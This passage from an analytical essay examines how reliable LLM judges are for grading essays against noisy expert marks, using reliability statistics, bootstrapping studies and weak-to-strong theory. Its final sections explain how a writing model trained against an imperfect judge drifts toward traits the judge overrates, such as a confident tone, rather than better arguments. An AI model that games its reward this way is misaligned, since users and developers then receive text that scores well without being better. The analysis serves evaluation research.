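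Yeadon and colleagues then had five models mark the scripts and compared each model's ranking with the markers' average. The highest correlation was 0.154, from Claude Opus 4.5, and several were slightly negative. But the same models had rank correlations of 0.61 to 0.69 on exam questions, and three of them reached 0.84 to 0.91 on scientific plots.

The data can't establish that the models are unable to mark essays. With an r of 0.035, the average of five markers has a reliability of 0.15, so even a perfect judge would be expected to correlate with it at only 0.39. The 95% confidence interval for Claude's correlation of 0.154 runs from −0.10 to 0.39. Dividing by 0.39 gives a correlation with the consensus score of anywhere from −0.26 to about 1. The interval for the ICC also includes zero, and if the ICC were zero, there would be no consensus to predict.

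Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that the unreliable human marks limit what they can claim, but write that such low reliability is not unusual for short essays marked by overall impression. Still, 0.035 is far below the 0.44 from the baccalauréat or the 0.54 among Cohen's trained essay graders. The scripts were probably very similar in quality, since those by students and AI received almost the same average mark (66.2 and 66.4), and combining five essays into one mark would have evened out some of the remaining differences.

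The size of the models' errors is even more misleading than the correlations. With a marking guide but no examples, the models' combined marks were off by 12.9 marks on average. Adding example essays with their marks cut the error to 3.2, less than half the typical gap between two human markers, but the rank correlation was still only 0.03. The models had learned roughly what marks to expect, but not which scripts deserved them. Giving every script the average mark would have produced an error of only about 2.3.

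The human marks are still useful for comparing large groups of scripts, because averaging over many scripts cancels most of the random error. The markers treated AI-written and student-written scripts alike, while the models gave lower marks to the AI-written ones in nearly all conditions. This is decent evidence that the models departed from the markers' consensus, though we can't tell from the marks which individual scripts the models misjudged.

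### Sixteen managers and one judge

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, also found little agreement among their experts, but reached a much more favourable conclusion about their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sixteen managers rated ten AI-written business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria, such as how well the decision respected the constraints. The average correlation between two managers' ratings was 0.158, while the judge's ratings correlated with the managers' mean at 0.715. Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with the managers' collective opinion more consistently than individual managers agree with each other.

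This comparison favours the judge, because 0.158 is the agreement between two noisy individual managers, while 0.715 is the judge's agreement with an average of sixteen managers, in which most of the noise cancels out. That average has a reliability of 0.75 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

A fair test would compare each manager with the mean of the other fifteen, which should give a correlation of about 0.34, or compare the judge with one manager at a time, which should give about 0.33, against 0.158 between managers. In either test, the judge's correlation is about twice a manager's, not four and a half times.

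The judge's implied correlation with the consensus score is 0.83, as high as the average of about eleven managers' ratings would reach. But the 40 data points come from only ten decisions, and a couple of unusually poor ones could produce much of the correlation. The managers also rated nearly everything highly, with an average of 4.58. When most ratings are 4 or 5, many are tied, so the correlation between two managers can be low even if they don't disagree much.

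The judge was considerably harsher, averaging 3.53, and came within one point of the managers' mean in only 57.5% of cases. A judge that always answered 4.5 would probably have done better on that measure, even though it could not tell decisions apart.

### Expert-rated philosophical arguments

The most direct test of judge models on philosophy uses Cooper and colleagues' dataset of rated critiques. The original version had 951 critiques, of which Emery Cooper had rated 946 and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, 211. The team ranked the models on pairs of critiques of the same position. If a model put a pair in the wrong order, its loss was the gap between Cooper's ratings. Mistakes about critiques that Cooper rated almost equally counted for little, which is sensible when small gaps may be noise.

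Averaged over 255 positions, GPT-5 had a loss of 0.080 and Claude Opus 4.1 a loss of 0.090, compared with 0.173 for random scores. The difference between the two models is well within the margin of error. It is hard to tell how good 0.080 is, because even a judge that knew the consensus score of every critique would have some loss due to errors in Cooper's ratings. The table ranks more than 40 models but includes no second expert for comparison. Oesterheld's ratings could provide that comparison for the positions where he rated at least two critiques.

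The later version of the dataset has an estimated ceiling of about 85, or a correlation of 0.85. By the attenuation formula, the expert ratings would then have a reliability of 0.85², or 0.72. That is much higher than 0.44, even though most critiques have only one rating. The difference is plausible because the critiques range from worthless to excellent. Three raters gave one reply to the derivation of "ought" from "is" scores of 0.95, 1.00 and 1.00, and they gave the weak objection that misled Claude Opus 4 scores near zero. A set containing only competent critiques would have a much lower ceiling.

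Two features of the original dataset could make judges look better than they are. Model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and long critiques by the team are almost always strong, so a judge could do well by recognising the author's style, as Cooper and colleagues warn. Cooper also went back over her largest disagreements with the strongest judge models. This probably corrected some real oversights, but it could not catch errors the models shared. Her final ratings may also have moved towards the models', in which case her errors would no longer be independent of theirs.

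The team did make the test harder in another way, by adding critiques on which the best judges disagreed. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Testing against a panel

The simplest remedy for noisy grades is to compare the judge's grades with the average of several experts' grades. The table shows how strongly a perfect judge's grades would correlate with a panel's average, using the values of r from the physics essays, the managers' ratings and the baccalauréat.

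| Experts in the panel | r = 0.035 | r = 0.158 | r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.96 |

Five experts are enough for a perfect judge of philosophy essays to reach a comfortably high level of measured agreement. On scripts like the physics ones, a perfect judge would reach only 0.61 even with sixteen experts, and a more varied set of scripts would raise this limit more than a larger panel would.

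Some essays need to be graded by more than one expert, even though panels are expensive. Suppose a developer can afford 250 readings and r, the correlation between two experts' grades, is 0.44. If five experts each grade the same 50 essays, a judge as good as one expert should correlate with their average at 0.59 and a perfect judge at 0.89. If the readings are instead spread over 250 essays, one each, the expected correlations are 0.44 and 0.66. These are closer together, but the larger number of essays makes each more precise, so the two designs distinguish the judges about equally well. With one reading per essay, however, the data would contain no evidence that r is 0.44, so the developer couldn't tell whether 0.66 was mediocre or perfect.

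### Dividing out the noise

Dividing the judge's correlation with one expert by √r estimates its correlation with the consensus score. If a judge correlates at 0.50 with a philosophy examiner, the corrected value is 0.50/0.66, or 0.75. If r were 0.35 or 0.55, which are also plausible, the corrected value would be 0.85 or 0.67, respectively. Any report of a corrected correlation should therefore include the uncertainty in both r and the raw correlation.

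When r is close to zero, the correction is worthless. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the physics essays is r = 0.11, and at that value the correction raises a raw correlation of 0.10 with one marker to 0.30. If r were 0.01, it would raise the same correlation to 1.

The correction also assumes that judges and experts track the same thing, which is simple to check. If two judges and two experts all track the same consensus score and otherwise make independent errors, the correlation between a judge and an expert should equal the square root of the product of the judge–judge and expert–expert correlations, and therefore lie between them.

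Wang, Makarova and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments*, found a different pattern when they compared experienced English teachers with three models on 141 literature reviews by graduate students, on topics such as pacifism and online learning. Agreement between models and humans was almost always lower than agreement among the humans or among the models. Differences in severity may explain part of this, since the weighted kappa they used penalises them. The rest suggests that the models were similar to one another in how they scored the reviews, and differed from the teachers. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may differ, but the result is a good reason not to treat agreement among several judge models as confirmation that they are right.

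### PRMSE

PRMSE, the proportional reduction in mean squared error, measures how much better a judge predicts the consensus score than someone who gives every essay the average mark:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared distance between judge and consensus score) / (variance of consensus scores)

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that gives every essay the average mark scores 0. Researchers can estimate both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction if two experts have marked some of the essays.

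Suppose experts' marks have a variance of 9, with 4 from the consensus scores and 5 from errors, so that r is 4/9, or 0.44. The mean squared difference between two experts' marks is then 10, because both contain errors, and half of that is the error variance of 5. If the mean squared difference between the judge's marks and one expert's is 7, subtracting 5 for the expert's errors leaves 2 as the mean squared difference between the judge's marks and the consensus scores. PRMSE is then 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. A developer who treated the expert's marks as the truth would get only 1 − 7/9, or 0.22.

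*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends PRMSE for this reason, and proposes comparing the AI's value with that of a second human rater. The comparison needs care because an expert's PRMSE can be negative. In the example, the PRMSE of a second expert's raw marks is 1 − 5/4, or −0.25, so by squared error they are worse than giving every essay the average mark. Any expert's raw marks have a negative PRMSE when r is below 0.5. A judge model can avoid a negative value just by keeping its scores near the average mark.

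A fair comparison first pulls both sets of marks towards the average by the amount that best predicts the true score. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) shows that the PRMSE of the best prediction is its squared correlation with the true score. For the second expert, this PRMSE is 0.44.

Guessing the average mark for every physics script would at least have produced a PRMSE of zero. But consensus scores accounted for only 3.5% of the total variance of 37, so the denominator would have been about 1.3. An error of one squared mark in the numerator would then change the result by more than 0.7.

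### Replacing one expert

Another approach is to test only whether an LLM judge can replace one of the experts. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) introduced a statistical test for this and found that models could sometimes replace humans. The test requires the same people to annotate every text, which is rare in philosophy datasets.

*AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. The procedure repeatedly samples texts and a few human annotations for each, then replaces one of the human annotations with the model's. The model passes if agreement among the annotations is not meaningfully lower after the replacement. About 100 texts are often enough, and models passed in roughly half of the real-world cases. Cooper and Oesterheld both rated at least 206 of the original critiques, so the test should be feasible for philosophical arguments.

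If the average correlation between members of a three-expert panel, r, is 0.44, replacing one expert with a judge whose consensus correlation is 0.50 lowers the average to 0.37. A reasonably large test would detect that drop. But if r is 0.035, replacing an expert with a judge that scores at random lowers the average only to 0.012, so any test that tolerates a drop of 0.05 would accept that judge.

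A test that only looks for a statistically significant drop is even easier to pass. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with panels of three experts who had answered questions about 24 cancer papers. On the multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three experts agreed 92% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was only 0.34. The researchers attributed the low alpha to the small panels and devised their own measures instead. On these measures, two models were statistically indistinguishable from the experts.

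A majority of two out of three is fairly easy to reach, since three people answering a three-option question at random would reach one 78% of the time. When experts' judgments are noisy, a test that finds no difference may only have been too weak to detect one. The theses that Adewumi and colleagues' students had to argue against included the claim that non-significant results indicate "no difference".

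### Errors that judges and experts share

All these methods measure how well a judge tracks the consensus score, including any errors the experts share. Suppose that half the variance in the consensus scores for a set of philosophy essays comes from the quality of the arguments, half comes from polished prose that graders mistake for good argument, and the two are uncorrelated. A judge that measured only polish would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the consensus score and zero with the quality of the arguments.

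If the correlation between experts (r) is 0.44, this judge would correlate with each expert at 0.47 and would pass a replacement test. Its PRMSE would be 0.50, compared with 0.44 for a second expert. A larger panel would only make the judge's success look more certain.

When reliability is low, a judge that tracks only an error the experts share can more easily match one expert. To match one, it needs that error to account for a share r of the consensus variance. That would be a large share in philosophy exams, 44%, but only 16% among the managers, and length or a confident tone could plausibly account for that much. The claim that a judge agrees with experts as well as they agree with each other is therefore weaker when the experts agree less.

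Finding such errors requires a test whose right answer doesn't depend on the graders. Yeadon and colleagues ran one on school and textbook physics questions by giving the models a deliberately false solution to mark against. The models' average error rose from 13% of the available marks with no solution to 32% with the false one, and on five longer questions all five models gave zero to answers that the human markers had judged fully correct. The rank correlation with the human marks was still 0.77, so a developer who looked only at rankings could easily have missed the problem. An equivalent test in philosophy would be to make one inference in a good essay invalid, leave the prose otherwise unchanged and check whether the judge lowers the score.

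## Whether a judge model can be more reliable than the experts who trained it

A judge model can repeat its own scores more exactly than a human grader can. It can also come closer to the consensus score than any one of the experts whose grades it learned from, though this depends on conditions that philosophy may not fully meet. But training on those grades gives it no way to correct errors that the experts share.

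### Repeating the same score

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model picks each word. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely one, so a judge with a fixed prompt should give the same essay the same score every time. Kayapınar's teachers were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.53 between their first and second marks. But consistency doesn't show that the scores are good, since a program that graded essays by counting their words would be just as consistent. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore has two small models score each response three times, and reports separately how often the three scores match and how well they agree with human ratings.

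A judge's verdicts can change a good deal from one run to the next. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, reran a judge of paired answers with the same instructions, and the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall score moved by only about one point. They would matter more in a reward, where each text gets its own score.

A judge that repeats its verdicts exactly can still be unstable, because a trivial change to its prompt could reverse the verdict when it rates two answers almost equally. When Yorke asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other instructions, results changed on 28.2 percentage points more prompts than in plain reruns. Telling the judge to put accuracy first changed results on 6.7 points more prompts than in the reruns, though the overall score barely moved. Not all of these changes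 are errors, since a judge with different criteria should reach some different verdicts.

*JudgeSense* (2026) isolates the effect of wording better because its paired instructions express the same request in different words. It covers 25 judges and 880 items, and compares each judge's agreement with itself when the prompt is reworded and when the same prompt is repeated. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and the drop was practically important on two of them. The least stable task used ordered ratings, as essay grading does. Within a single model family, larger models were not reliably more stable.

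Judge models' sensitivity to wording varies a great deal between tasks. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures this sensitivity and counts a judge as consistent if it scores 0.10 or less. Judges of text generally scored below 0.30 and several met the standard, while judges of images scored between 0.16 and 1.32.

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that the order of two texts can also change the verdict. The form of the question can change it too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges often scored one answer higher but preferred the other in a direct comparison. GPT-5-Chat was more consistent than most, but still did poorly on the harder test set.

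*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) describes a more demanding check than repeating the same prompt. Five judges, all at temperature zero, see every pair of answers in both orders and under three versions of the rubric, so each judge gives six verdicts per pair. Averaging such verdicts would remove some of the error from order and wording, which rerunning one prompt at temperature zero can't do. A developer can easily ask a judge model six times, whereas an expert who rereads an essay six times will remember it. A developer can therefore make a judge more consistent than an expert, but should measure that consistency across orders and wordings.

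### Learning the average from noisy grades

Suppose five philosophy essays each raise a good objection to utilitarianism and answer it in one sentence, and each has a consensus score of 10 out of 20. Five experts grade one essay each, giving grades of 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13.

The judge can't detect any relevant difference between the essays, so it must give them all the same score. Training adjusts that score to minimize its average squared distance from the grades.

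| Judge's score | Squared distances from the five grades | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4, 0, 1, 4, 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 9, 1, 0, 1, 9 | 4 |
| 11 | 16, 4, 1, 0, 4 | 5 |
| 13 | 36, 16, 9, 4, 0 | 13 |

For any score s the judge gives, the average squared difference between s and the experts' grades is 4 + (s − 10)². The 4 comes from the experts' errors and doesn't depend on s, so the average is smallest when s is 10, the experts' average grade. A judge that minimizes it therefore matches the consensus score exactly, while the experts' own grades are typically 2 marks away.

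No essay had more than one grader, but the judge averaged across similar essays, so the experts' errors cancelled out just as they would have if all five had graded the same essay. The errors cancelled more completely here than usual. With random errors of this size, the average of five grades would typically differ from the consensus score by 0.9 marks, and the average of a hundred by 0.2.

To be more reliable than the experts, the judge also has to output the average of their grades. If it sampled each grade as often as the experts gave it, it would reproduce their errors. The judge in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* avoids this because its grade is already an average.

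Real essays don't come in identical groups, so a judge has to learn how much each feature of an essay matters. Suppose that experts' marks have a variance of 9, with 4 from consensus scores and 5 from independent errors, and that the judge can detect 20 features that explain 60% of the variance in consensus scores. The remaining 40%, a variance of 1.6, looks like noise to the judge. A standard approximation for a fitted linear formula gives its scores an error variance of

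20 × (5 + 1.6) / number of essays

| | Correlation with the consensus score |
|---|---|
| Judge trained on 100 essays | 0.62 |
| Judge trained on 200 essays | 0.69 |
| Judge trained on 1,000 essays | 0.75 |
| Judge trained on unlimited essays | 0.77 |
| One expert | 0.67 |
| Average of two experts | 0.78 |

The judge becomes more reliable than a single expert after training on about 160 essays, but it never quite matches the average of two experts. With unlimited essays, a judge is more reliable than one expert only if the features it can detect explain a larger share of the consensus variance than r, which is 4/9 in this example. This condition is easier to meet when experts agree less.

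A judge needs enough essays to separate the effects of different features from chance, and it needs graders whose errors are independent. If one person supplies nearly all the grades, as Cooper did for her team's dataset, the judge will also learn that person's tastes. In the earlier illustration, a philosophy grader's two readings of the same essays correlated at 0.70. A perfect model of that grader would correlate with the consensus score at √(0.44/0.70), or 0.79, compared with 0.66 for the grader's own marks. Further grades from the same person could not raise the judge above 0.79.

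Using several graders doesn't help much if each one gets a different kind of essay. If a strict grader marks all the essays on Kant, for example, the judge model may learn to give essays on Kant low scores. Assigning essays to graders at random prevents this.

The hardest condition to meet in philosophy is that the judge can detect what makes an essay good. Two essays may look alike except that one changes the meaning of "freedom" halfway through its argument. A judge that misses the change will give both essays roughly the average grade for the pair, and any philosopher who notices it will grade them more accurately. The judge's scores could still be closer to the consensus than that philosopher's across the whole batch.

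### Statistical models of human judges

Psychologists tested a simpler version of this idea long before language models existed. They fitted a formula to predict an expert's judgments from the information the expert had seen, then checked whether the formula predicted real outcomes better than the expert did.

In the best-known test of this question, *Man versus Model of Man* (1970), Goldberg reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the ratings and the weighted sums with the diagnoses.

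| | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |

Goldberg fitted a formula to each of 29 psychologists' judgments, and 86% of the formulas were more accurate than the psychologist they were based on. When he fitted them to only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still were. The gain was small, however, and averaging the judgments of all 29 psychologists improved accuracy more than modelling one of them.

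Goldberg also estimated separately how much a formula gains by being consistent and how much it loses by missing some of the expert's insight. A typical psychologist who applied their own weights with perfect consistency would have reached a correlation of 0.31. Inconsistency reduced this to about 0.24, and insight that the formula didn't capture raised it by 0.04 or 0.05. A formula beats its expert only if the gain is larger than the loss. In philosophy the loss could be much larger, because it would include everything a philosopher notices in an essay and the judge doesn't.

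Later results are mostly consistent with Goldberg's. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 259 judgment tasks, many of them laboratory experiments (the published 2008 version counts 249). On average, human judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the outcomes, while formulas fitted to the judges' predictions had a correlation of 0.64.

Formulas based on experts' judgments aren't always more accurate than the experts. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* describes a study by Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were correct for about 74% of firms, and formulas based on their judgments were correct for about 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled the badly skewed financial ratios and reran the analysis, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than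 the officers they were based on, so the result depended on how the information was coded.

When a model of an expert outperforms the expert, some of its advantage may come from applying any sensible formula consistently, so its success doesn't prove that it has captured the expert's wisdom. In a 1971 study, Dawes compared ways of predicting how the faculty of a psychology department would later rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings, which were usable for only 23 of the 111 students, correlated with the faculty's at 0.19. A formula fitted to the faculty's ratings reached 0.38, and giving equal weight to test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. In *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, Dawes also found that linear formulas with random weights beat human judges, provided that each piece of information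 counted in the right direction.

These results only partly apply to philosophy. The experts in these studies usually worked from information that someone had already turned into numbers. Dawes argues that people are good at choosing and coding the relevant information but bad at combining it. A formula takes over only the combining. A judge model reading a philosophy essay has to do both, including working out whether an objection succeeds, where experts should have the biggest advantage.

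The tasks also had a standard to check the judgments against, because Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies without one. A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), found that formulas improved on their judges more when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was a test score or another person's opinion. The formula's correlation with the standard was 0.06 higher than the judges' for Dawes's admissions committee, where the standard was faculty ratings, and 0.05 lower for general practitioners whose prescribing decisions were compared with an expert's. Grading philosophy is closer to these two cases than to predicting bankruptcies.

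### Imitators that outperform their teachers

Chess gives a cleaner demonstration. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in human games. Models trained only on games by players rated up to 1000 or 1300 reached a rating of roughly 1450 to 1500.

The chess models outperformed the players they were trained on only at a temperature near zero. If a model chooses moves as often as the players did, its expected result is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them. A model that always chooses the likeliest move in effect takes a majority vote, in which few of the others vote for one player's blunder. Most of the benefit came from a few positions where the vote avoided a serious mistake.

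The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the games were not varied enough. A player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. If that is right, more of the gap between 1500 and 2000 comes from errors that players rated 1500 share, which a vote can't remove. They also stress that their results show a model removing human errors, not discovering solutions beyond human ability.

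Their theory also covers experts with different specialties. Suppose five experts choose among ten answers, and only one knows the topic. If the other four guess at random, the right answer gets 28% of the choices (20% from the specialist and 8% from lucky guesses), while each wrong answer gets 8%. The vote picks the right answer although four of the five experts know nothing about the topic. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this work with simulated experts who each knew part of a body of facts. They again found that some kinds of diversity in the data helped the model surpass the experts.

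Philosophers grading outside their specialty rarely guess at random, though. If four of five graders don't know the literature on a topic, they may all mistake a familiar objection for an original one and outvote the fifth.

Machine learning researchers have studied a similar problem with weaker models as the teachers. Burns and colleagues made the question prominent in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), where they trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. They hoped a strong model would infer the intended task from the labels and then do it better than its teacher. If a judge model can do this, and already knows a lot of philosophy, it might need expert grades mainly to learn which of its abilities to apply.

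Later theory describes when a student model can outperform the weak teacher that trained it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows that the student's potential performance depends on how accurate and well calibrated the teacher is, and on what the training rewards. Training for too long makes the student copy the teacher's errors. Under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. The five essays fit this pattern, because the graders' average squared error is 4, the judge's is 0, and the average squared distance between them is 4. When the assumptions fail, disagreement is not a sign of improvement, since a judge that scored essays by length would disagree with philosophers a great deal without being more reliable.

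### Errors that the graders share

Suppose the five essays on utilitarianism deserve an 8, and every grader tends to add 2 marks because they are written confidently. The grades are still 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13, and the judge still learns to give 10. With a million more grades, it would settle on 10 more firmly.

The judge is still more accurate than a typical grader in this case, with a squared error of 4 compared with an average of 8 for the five grades. Training removed the half of the graders' squared error that came from individual differences, but not the half that came from their shared error.

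A judge can also be closer than an expert to the consensus score but further from quality. Suppose the marks still have a variance of 9, but of the consensus variance of 4, 3 comes from the quality of the arguments and 1 from polished prose. The judge has unlimited grades to learn from, and it detects all of the polish but only a third of the variance in quality.

| | Correlation with consensus score | Correlation with quality |
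|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Judge | 0.71 | 0.41 |

Polish accounts for a quarter of the variance in the experts' consensus but half of the variance in the judge's scores, because the judge detects polish more easily than the other qualities the experts reward. Training the judge on more grades would not change this.

In Goldberg's study, comparison with actual diagnoses revealed an error that the psychologists shared. Accuracy rose from 0.28 for one psychologist to 0.35 for the average of 29, which implies that their ratings correlated with one another at about 0.63. Even an unlimited panel would therefore have stayed at about 0.35. But a formula derived from the diagnoses, which simply added three of the test's scales and subtracted two others, reached 0.44, so the psychologists as a group had been weighting the scales badly. The formula was also ahead in the three samples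 that Goldberg lists as uncontaminated, although in one of them its lead was only 0.27 to 0.26.

Dawes recounts a more extreme result from a study by Einhorn. Doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded specific features and rated the overall severity. Their ratings barely correlated with how long the patients lived, but a formula based on the recorded features did predict survival. Modelling the ratings did not help; Kaufmann and Wittmann list a change in correlation of −0.01. The doctors' observations contained useful information, but a model trained on their ratings could not recover it.

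This is a reason to ask philosophy graders for more than an overall mark. They could also record whether the essay states its opponent's view correctly, whether the main inference is valid and whether an objection has an answer. Nobody has an outcome measure for essays, comparable to survival time for patients, that would show how best to weight these judgments. But developers could at least check whether the overall marks fail to reflect something the graders noticed.

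A judge model avoids an error its graders share only when the cause of the error can't be inferred from the judge's input. If Weiss's teachers had all heard that a certain essay came from a gifted child, a judge trained on their marks but shown only the essays would have no information about which pupils had been described that way. As long as the descriptions were unrelated to the writing, the judge would average out their effect. Confident prose is part of the text, so a judge can learn to reward it as easily as the graders did.

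### How much expert labelling a judge can save

Even if a judge is more accurate than one expert, a developer still needs experts to check this and to measure the judge's bias. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 10,000 essays from a new writing model. Experts grade a random 200 of them and pass 60%, while the judge passes 72% of the same 200. The judge is 12 percentage points too generous on this sample, so the corrected pass rate for all the essays is about 58%. This estimate uses the judge's many verdicts to reduce the effect of chance and the experts' grades to remove the judge's bias.

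Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how many expert labels such methods can save. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each expert label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²) labels

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. They then proved that if the judge is right no more often than the model it is evaluating, ρ² is at most 0.5 for pass/fail verdicts. The judge can therefore at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

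For example, suppose the judge flags all 200 wrong answers in a set of 1,000, but also flags 200 good ones. It is right about 800 answers, ρ² is 0.375, and 100 expert labels are as informative as 160 would be without the judge. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, using a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. A judge that gives probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts reduces the number somewhat further, but still by no more than half when evaluating stronger models.

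High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. If experts pass 90% of essays and the judge passes 90% at random, they will agree 82% of the time. The judge also has no overall bias, but its verdicts save nothing because ρ is zero.

Dorner and colleagues treat the expert label as the truth, but the limit is tighter for philosophy essays with one noisy grade each. A judge that gave every essay its consensus score would have a squared correlation (ρ²) of only 0.44 with a single expert's grades, so combining its scores with 100 expert grades would give an estimate at most as precise as one from about 180 expert grades alone. The judge might be much better than any of the experts, but the developer can't assume that and has to estimate the judge's bias from grades that contain the experts' errors.

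The limit of two doesn't apply if judging is much easier than writing, or if developers have plenty of data for training a specialised judge. It may well be easier to spot a bad argument than to write a good one, although the disputes among Cooper and colleagues' graders suggest that the difference is modest for the best critiques. The result also concerns measuring a writing model's average score, so a judge can still provide millions of rewards during training, which no panel of philosophers could do.

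### More essays or more graders per essay

A developer with a fixed number of expert readings can spread them over many essays or concentrate them on a few. Spreading them is usually better for training. Suppose experts can provide 600 readings to train the earlier judge with 20 detectable features.

| Design | Judge's correlation with the consensus score |
|---|---|
| 600 essays, one grader each | 0.74 |
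| 200 essays, three graders each | 0.73 |
| 120 essays, five graders each | 0.71 |

Having more graders per essay reduces only the graders' errors. Having more essays reduces those errors too, and also helps the judge average over merits it can't detect. The difference is small, so a developer who has other reasons for using several graders per essay loses little accuracy. The total number of graders matters more, because a judge trained on the grades of a few people learns their tastes. Thirty philosophers who each grade 20 different essays provide the same 600 readings as two who grade 300 each, but a judge trained on their grades should be closer to the consensus of the profession.

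The balance changes if new essays are expensive. If obtaining an essay costs as much as c readings, the best number of graders per essay is approximately

√(c × error variance / undetected variance)

where the undetected variance is the part of the consensus variance that the judge's features miss. With the values above, 5 and 1.6, the answer is about two graders when an essay costs as much as one reading, and about three when it costs as much as three. Essays written by a language model cost almost nothing, so one grader each is enough. Commissioned essays by trained philosophers are expensive, and it makes sense to get more than one opinion on each.

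A developer may also run out of suitable essays. With 200 essays and one grade each, the judge reaches 0.69. A second grade for every essay would raise this to 0.72, close to the 0.73 it could reach with 200 new essays.

Test essays do need several graders each, because a developer can't otherwise estimate r. Based on his results, Goldberg similarly recommends using the average of many experts' judgments when accuracy matters more than the experts' time, and a model of that average when it doesn't.

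With 600 readings, a reasonable plan is to have one expert grade each of 450 training essays and three experts grade each of another 50 essays for testing. If r is 0.44, the estimate from the test essays would have a standard error of about 0.09, which is rough but much better than guessing.

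## Training a writing model against an imperfect judge

A fixed test set measures a judge on texts that were not written to score well with it. Once a developer uses the judge as a reward, the writing model's texts shift towards whatever the judge scores highly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) states the premise of such training, that raising the average reward should also raise average quality if the reward is a good proxy for quality. Quality may not rise even if the judge agrees well with experts on a test set, because training favours texts that the judge overrates, and the test set may have contained hardly any of them.

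### Choosing the best of 16 drafts

The simplest use of a judge involves no training. A language model writes 16 drafts of a philosophy essay, the judge scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. If quality also follows a bell curve and has a correlation of ρ with the scores, the expected gain in quality is

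gain = 1.77 × ρ standard deviations

| Judge's correlation with quality (ρ) | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 1.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 1.77 | 1.17 |
| 0.90 | 1.77 | 1.59 |

The score rises by the same amount in every row, so a developer who looked only at scores couldn't tell a good judge from a poor one.

If r is 0.44 and the consensus score tracks quality, a single expert has a ρ of 0.66. A judge only as good as one expert therefore still gives about two thirds of the possible gain. If consensus scores have a standard deviation of 2 marks out of 20, the chosen draft should be about 2.3 marks better than an average one.

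That estimate is probably too high, because ρ has to be the correlation among drafts by one model on one question, and such drafts vary less in quality than essays by different people. If they vary half as much and the judge's errors stay the same size, ρ falls from 0.66 to about 0.40, and the gain falls from 2.3 marks to 0.7.

### A trait that the judge overrates

Suppose that part of the judge's error comes from overrating a confident tone, perhaps because the graders it learned from did. Suppose also that its scores correlate at 0.66 with quality and 0.5 with confidence, and that quality and confidence are unrelated. If the judge picks its favorite of 16 drafts, that draft will on average be 1.17 standard deviations better than a typical draft and 0.88 standard deviations more confident.

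Training repeats this kind of selection many times and makes the model write more like the winners. Early rounds may bring real improvement, but the model will eventually struggle to find better arguments, while it can easily keep sounding more confident. Suppose that after some training the drafts vary only a quarter as much in quality as they did at first, but just as much in confidence. The table shows the gains from one more selection, in standard deviations of the original drafts.

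| | First round | Later round |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in quality | 1.17 | 0.10 |
| Gain in confidence | 0.88 | 1.15 |
| Judge's correlation with quality on the current drafts | 0.66 | 0.22 |

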